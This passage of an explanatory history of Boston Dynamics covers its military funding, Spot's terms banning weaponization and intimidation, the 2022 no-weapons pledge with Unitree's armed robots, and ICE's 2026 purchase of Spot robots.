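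Boston Dynamics was a military contractor in the ordinary sense of the term, since Defense Department contracts paid for most of its best-known robots. Raibert's reported view makes more sense as a description of his motives. He had wanted to understand legged movement since before DARPA funded him, and much of what the agency bought from him was research that also had civilian uses. Atlas, for example, went to a disaster-relief contest. LS3 is harder to fit into this account, because the Marines helped pay for it and Raibert himself had promoted it as a way to make troops more effective in combat.

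In 2024 Raibert told the podcast, without drawing any such distinction, that there may have been some competition for DARPA funding, "which we got a lot of, got very good ..." He also spoke with affection of Ed Tovar, a Marine he met through that work. When anyone said that something couldn't be done, Tovar would ask "Why not?", and Raibert credits him with teaching him to ask the same question.

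### A robot for the house

After Google bought Boston Dynamics, Google's co-founder Larry Page asked at a meeting whether the company could make a robot of about 60 pounds that would be less intimidating than BigDog in a house with people in it. Raibert said it could. The company built a prototype of that size, its first robot to run on electric motors alone, without hydraulics. Raibert says Page's request inspired Spot much as it exists today.

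A robot for the home didn't have to carry LS3's load, so it could be small and run on a battery. But Raibert found that a house was in some ways harder for a robot than the woods. In the woods it could take any path up a hill, and nobody minded if it scraped a tree. Indoors it couldn't bang into the walls or leave scuff marks.

Atlas became smaller too, and in February 2016 the company showed a version about 5 feet tall, more than a foot shorter than the one in the contest. Raibert still loved hydraulics, and his engineers had designed their own valves for Atlas because most of those on the market followed designs from 1950s aircraft. The new valves were smaller and lighter, so the whole robot could be too. The engineers also fitted a motor, pump, filters and cooling into a power unit the size of a football. The unit weighed 11 pounds and produced five kilowatts, or nearly seven horsepower.

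In November 2017 Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas doing a backflip. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the video had inspired admiration and fear. Raibert's laboratory had made simpler robots do flips in the 1980s, and he explained on the podcast that the basic calculation is the same. The height of the jump determines how long the robot has to turn over. A robot that leaves the ground at upward speed v and lands at the same height is in the air for 2v/g seconds, where g is gravitational acceleration. At three meters per second that is about 0.6 seconds, so the robot has to rotate at about 1.6 turns per second to land on its feet. It spins faster if it pulls in its legs, like a gymnast in a tuck.

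Before the backflip, on June 8, 2017, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it had agreed to sell Boston Dynamics and Schaft to SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. The companies did not disclose the price. Boston Dynamics' net defense awards for that year were minus $79,796.

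## The refusal to arm robots and its limits, 2019 to 2026

Boston Dynamics had worked mostly to order for more than 25 years when it launched Spot, its four-legged electric robot, in 2019. In June 2020 it began selling Spot online for just under $75,000. DARPA's contracts had specified each robot's purpose, but the company would have much less say over what public buyers did with Spot after delivery. It therefore required online buyers to agree not to arm Spot or intentionally use it as a weapon, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale*. Michael Perry, the company's vice president for business development, said in the Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions* that its key goal was to "make sure people trust robots".

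### What Spot's buyers agree to

The December 11, 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* prohibits "intentional use of the Product to harm or intimidate any person or animal". Customers also may not use Spot "as a weapon" or "to enable any weapon". The last phrase could matter most to an army, because a robot can help someone fire a weapon without carrying one. A Spot that located a target for a distant gunner might break the rule, but the company doesn't define "enable".

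A customer who breaks these rules loses the warranty. The license for Spot's software ends automatically, and Boston Dynamics may "disable some or all Product functionality". If the robot injures someone, the customer has to defend the company against the resulting claims. The contract's usual bar on suing for indirect losses no longer applies, so Boston Dynamics could in principle seek damages for harm to its wider business.

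The company can do any of this only if it finds out about the misuse. The customer takes ownership on delivery, and Boston Dynamics reserves no right to inspect the robot afterwards or to take it back because of how the customer used it. The company also doesn't explain how it would disable a robot, which would presumably be harder if the owner kept it off the internet.

American police forces and other public safety agencies have extra duties. Before the first delivery, they must adopt a policy on how they will use Spot and publish its provisions. The policy should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization, which means mounting a weapon on a robot or otherwise adapting it to hurt people. They must also enroll in a basic training course.

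Some people objected to unarmed robots too. The New York Police Department suspended its limited use of Spot in 2021 after critics attacked the robot's cost and its role in surveillance. The department later resumed the program and bought two of the robots, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). The French Army also drew criticism for testing Spot as a scout for combat missions.

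### The 2022 pledge, clause by clause

On October 6, 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies promised in a letter not to weaponize their robots. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of inexpensive robot dogs. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) was the first report of the letter.

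The signers' main promise was that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". They made the same promise about the software they develop for advanced robotics, and promised not to support anyone else in weaponizing either. A signer could argue that the words "general-purpose" exclude a robot it designed only for combat. But a Boston Dynamics spokesperson said in Vice's *Robot Dog Maker Boston Dynamics Pledges Not to Let Its Robots Kill* that the company had made a broader commitment not to weaponize "any of our robots, period".

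The promise about customers is weaker. The companies wrote that "when possible" they would carefully review what customers intended to do with the robots. They didn't explain what would make a review impossible. A review of intentions also can't catch a buyer who lies or changes plans after delivery. On technical safeguards, the signers promised only to "explore the development" of features that might reduce the risk, so they could keep that promise without installing any.

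The companies also made an exception for governments, writing that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Vice called this a hedge, because those technologies include some of the weapons that worry critics most. The letter better supports a narrower reading, in which the signers declined to criticize weapons that governments already had but didn't give themselves permission to arm their own robots for a government. The exception could widen over time, though, because armed robot dogs will also be "existing technologies" once armies routinely use them.

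The pledge does not forbid military customers or military money, so the Naval Research Laboratory's 2023 order for a Spot package did not violate it. In a blog post about the pledge, Boston Dynamics said it was committed to partnering with police departments and "military or government agencies charged with keeping the public safe". The companies also set no penalty for breaking the pledge and named nobody to check whether they kept it.

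### Playter's reasons and Raibert's silence

Robert Playter, who had joined Raibert's laboratory as a doctoral student, spoke for the pledge as Boston Dynamics' chief executive. He told Axios in a statement that he was concerned about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots they had bought. He wanted laws against such misuse because people would not broadly accept the technology until they could trust it.

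Playter returned to this in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He described online videos of people strapping guns to robots and warned that somebody could use such a mobile machine to hurt people from a distance. He argued that the industry will grow more slowly if people think a robot is going to harm them. He wanted to draw a "bright line". The company also had a policy director whose job included talking to regulators.

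This argument is partly commercial. It gives Boston Dynamics a reason to keep its promise as long as it hopes to sell robots to factories and the public. It has much less to do with whether an army should have armed robots, a question most factory managers could ignore when choosing a machine to inspect pipes.

Raibert seems to have made no public statement about the pledge or about arming robots. He was no longer chief executive when the company published the letter. A 2023 TIME profile describes him as chairman of Boston Dynamics and reports that he was assembling a team to work on the ethics of AI. He rejected the fear that people might lose control of AI, comparing it to a one-year-old whom nobody would refuse to teach because of what the child might one day do. The profile doesn't give his view of weapons, although it mentions that the company's robots act as sentries at military bases.

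Raibert's closest known remarks date from about 2010, when he told The Engineer he was unsure how far a designer is responsible for what others do with a robot. In 2024 he spoke about fear of robots in general, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast that the media like to call Spot terrifying, but that people at his talks want to pet it and pose for selfies. As chairman he may well have agreed with the pledge, but the public statements came from Playter and the company.

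### Unitree signed, and armies armed its robots

Three months before Unitree signed, a video appeared of one of its robots firing a weapon. Alexander Atamanov, a Russian hoverbike maker, had reportedly armed the robot (Military Times, 2022). The signers condemned this sort of makeshift effort by individuals.

Soldiers later armed robots too. Chinese state television showed an armed Unitree robot accompanying Chinese troops on an exercise, Martina (2026) reported for Reuters in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. The broadcaster also showed a modified Unitree B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. In September 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to Unitree's smaller Go1 so they could fire it remotely. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology but is not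 a sanction.

None of this proves that Unitree broke the pledge. Martina does not report who mounted the rifle or whether Unitree helped. The company has said that its robots are for civilian use, and it did not respond to Reuters. It is very unlikely that Unitree helped the Marines with the launcher. If Unitree knowingly helped the Chinese army arm a robot, it broke the pledge. If the army bought the robot through ordinary channels and modified it, the weak point was the promise to review customers "when possible". Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and its Go2 costs $1,600, so it can't know much about each buyer.

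The same Reuters investigation found that American military money had helped make Unitree's robots possible. From 2010 to 2020 the US Army funded the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a research program that brought together universities, government laboratories and companies. Its members included Boston Dynamics, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, and its leading commercial partner was the company that makes the Abrams tank.

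In 2016 Pennsylvania researchers in the program removed heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the robot's legs, so the legs could better sense and respond to the ground. They were building on DARPA-funded work at an MIT laboratory. The MIT laboratory then combined the Pennsylvania features with added strength in a small robot called Mini Cheetah, which it presented in 2019. Ben Katz, who helped develop Mini Cheetah, told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". The researchers had published their findings openly, so Unitree did nothing underhanded. Its founder had cited both universities' work in his master's thesis.

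Martina notes that Spot used different technology and does not credit Boston Dynamics with the designs that Unitree adopted. But the company's membership in the alliance shows that its ties to military research outlasted BigDog. If it stayed until the end, it was still part of an Army research program when it began selling Spot with a ban on weapons.

### The immigration agency's order

On August 27, 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published a plan to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might be dangerous for its staff. Popa (2026), in *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs*, reported that ICE planned to buy them at a fixed price and without competition. ICE listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance but did not explain why. Caldwell (2026), in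 *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push*, reported that the agency posted a market-research notice about robot dogs the next day, with no guarantee of an order.

The plan attracted attention because ICE was carrying out the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, and its officers had been involved in several fatal shootings and clashes with protesters. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) quotes Boston Dynamics' response that "any attempted weaponization" of its robots "is strictly prohibited". The company added that it sold Spot to many government agencies, typically for jobs such as search and rescue or inspecting suspicious packages. It did not answer questions about what would happen if a customer broke its rules.

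ICE went ahead with the purchase. Wriston and Chapin (2026) reviewed the federal contract record for *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* and reported that ICE signed a $1,304,296 order on September 25 with RADeCO, a Connecticut distributor of Boston Dynamics' robots. ICE sought no competing bids, under a rule for cases where only one company can meet an agency's needs. It ordered the Cerberus, a version of Spot that RADeCO customizes for bomb disposal and for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The money would buy 17 robots at Spot's 2020 price, but the customized version presumably costs more. The order was due to run until November 24, and it is not clear whether ICE has received the robots.

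Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that ICE would use the robots to search hazardous areas such as tunnels at the southwestern border. The order was for ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs. Wriston and Chapin could not establish why a tactical office needed the full detection package, and ICE did not immediately respond to their questions.

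The 2022 pledge allows unarmed robots for law enforcement agencies, so Spot's other rules are more relevant here. Officers could send a Spot into a tunnel to check for gas, as the company intends, but using one to frighten a family out of a house would break the ban on intimidation even without a weapon. In its ethical principles, Boston Dynamics also refuses to work with anyone who wants to use its robots in a way that violates privacy or civil rights laws.

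It is less certain how these rules bind ICE. Boston Dynamics' terms define the customer as the person or organization named on the sales order. ICE bought from RADeCO, a distributor, so its obligations may depend on what RADeCO wrote into their contract. The terms also require a law enforcement customer to publish a policy before the first delivery. Neither NHPR nor Wriston and Chapin mention one from ICE.

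Boston Dynamics did not loosen its ban to make this sale. In September 2026 its website still carried the December 2025 terms, the latest known version of the policy, and its statement about ICE repeated them.

### The argument over consistency

Critics of the 2022 pledge soon brought up the company's past. Vice cited the DARPA money behind Atlas and the French trial, and argued that an unarmed robot "can still help kill people". Gizmodo found the company's principles open to interpretation because its users included police and military units. The strongest criticism is that Boston Dynamics can't credibly refuse weapons after building its business on defense awards, which totaled at least $154.2 million by 2013.

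An obvious defense is that Boston Dynamics' military robots were unarmed research machines. The company's spokesperson did not use this argument with Vice and cited the terms of sale and ethical principles instead. But the argument fits the view Markoff attributed to Raibert, that the company was merely trying to advance robotics.

Boston Dynamics' past military contracts don't logically contradict its pledge against armed robots, because the company has never promised to stay away from the military. It can build unarmed robots for an army and refuse to mount guns on them, just as a company can sell trucks to an army and refuse to make tanks.

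There is some reason to believe the promise. Boston Dynamics put the ban into contracts with paying customers and has kept it for at least six years, and Playter's argument about trust gives the company a business reason to continue. But the ban has not been tested much. The company adopted it after its defense work had shrunk to a small fraction of its former size, so refusing weapons probably cost it little. In its blog post about the pledge, Boston Dynamics wrote that it "has long opposed the weaponization of our robots". But there is no known public ban from the years when the Pentagon was its main customer, and Raibert's answer to The Engineer was much less definite.

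Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that did not sign the pledge, gives some idea of the sales a refusal might cost. According to Martina, it has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60 robots, which sell for more than $165,000 each, mostly to military and government customers. But those customers mainly use them for surveillance and search, much of which Boston Dynamics' rules would allow. Boston Dynamics may be giving up only the customers who want a weapon or the option to add one later.

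The reply about research machines is only partly right. BigDog, LS3, PETMAN and Atlas were all unarmed, but the Marines tested LS3 as possible equipment, and its load could have included mortars. A robot that carries a mortar to a fight arguably helps "enable" a weapon, so LS3's intended job might have violated Spot's current terms.

Calling a project "research" also doesn't determine how people will use the results. The Army's alliance paid for better legs and motors, and its researchers published what they learned. Within a decade, Chinese troops were holding exercises with an armed robot from a company that had drawn on that work. The example weakens any defense based on the military robots having been unarmed, though belonging to the alliance doesn't by itself make Boston Dynamics responsible for what happened.
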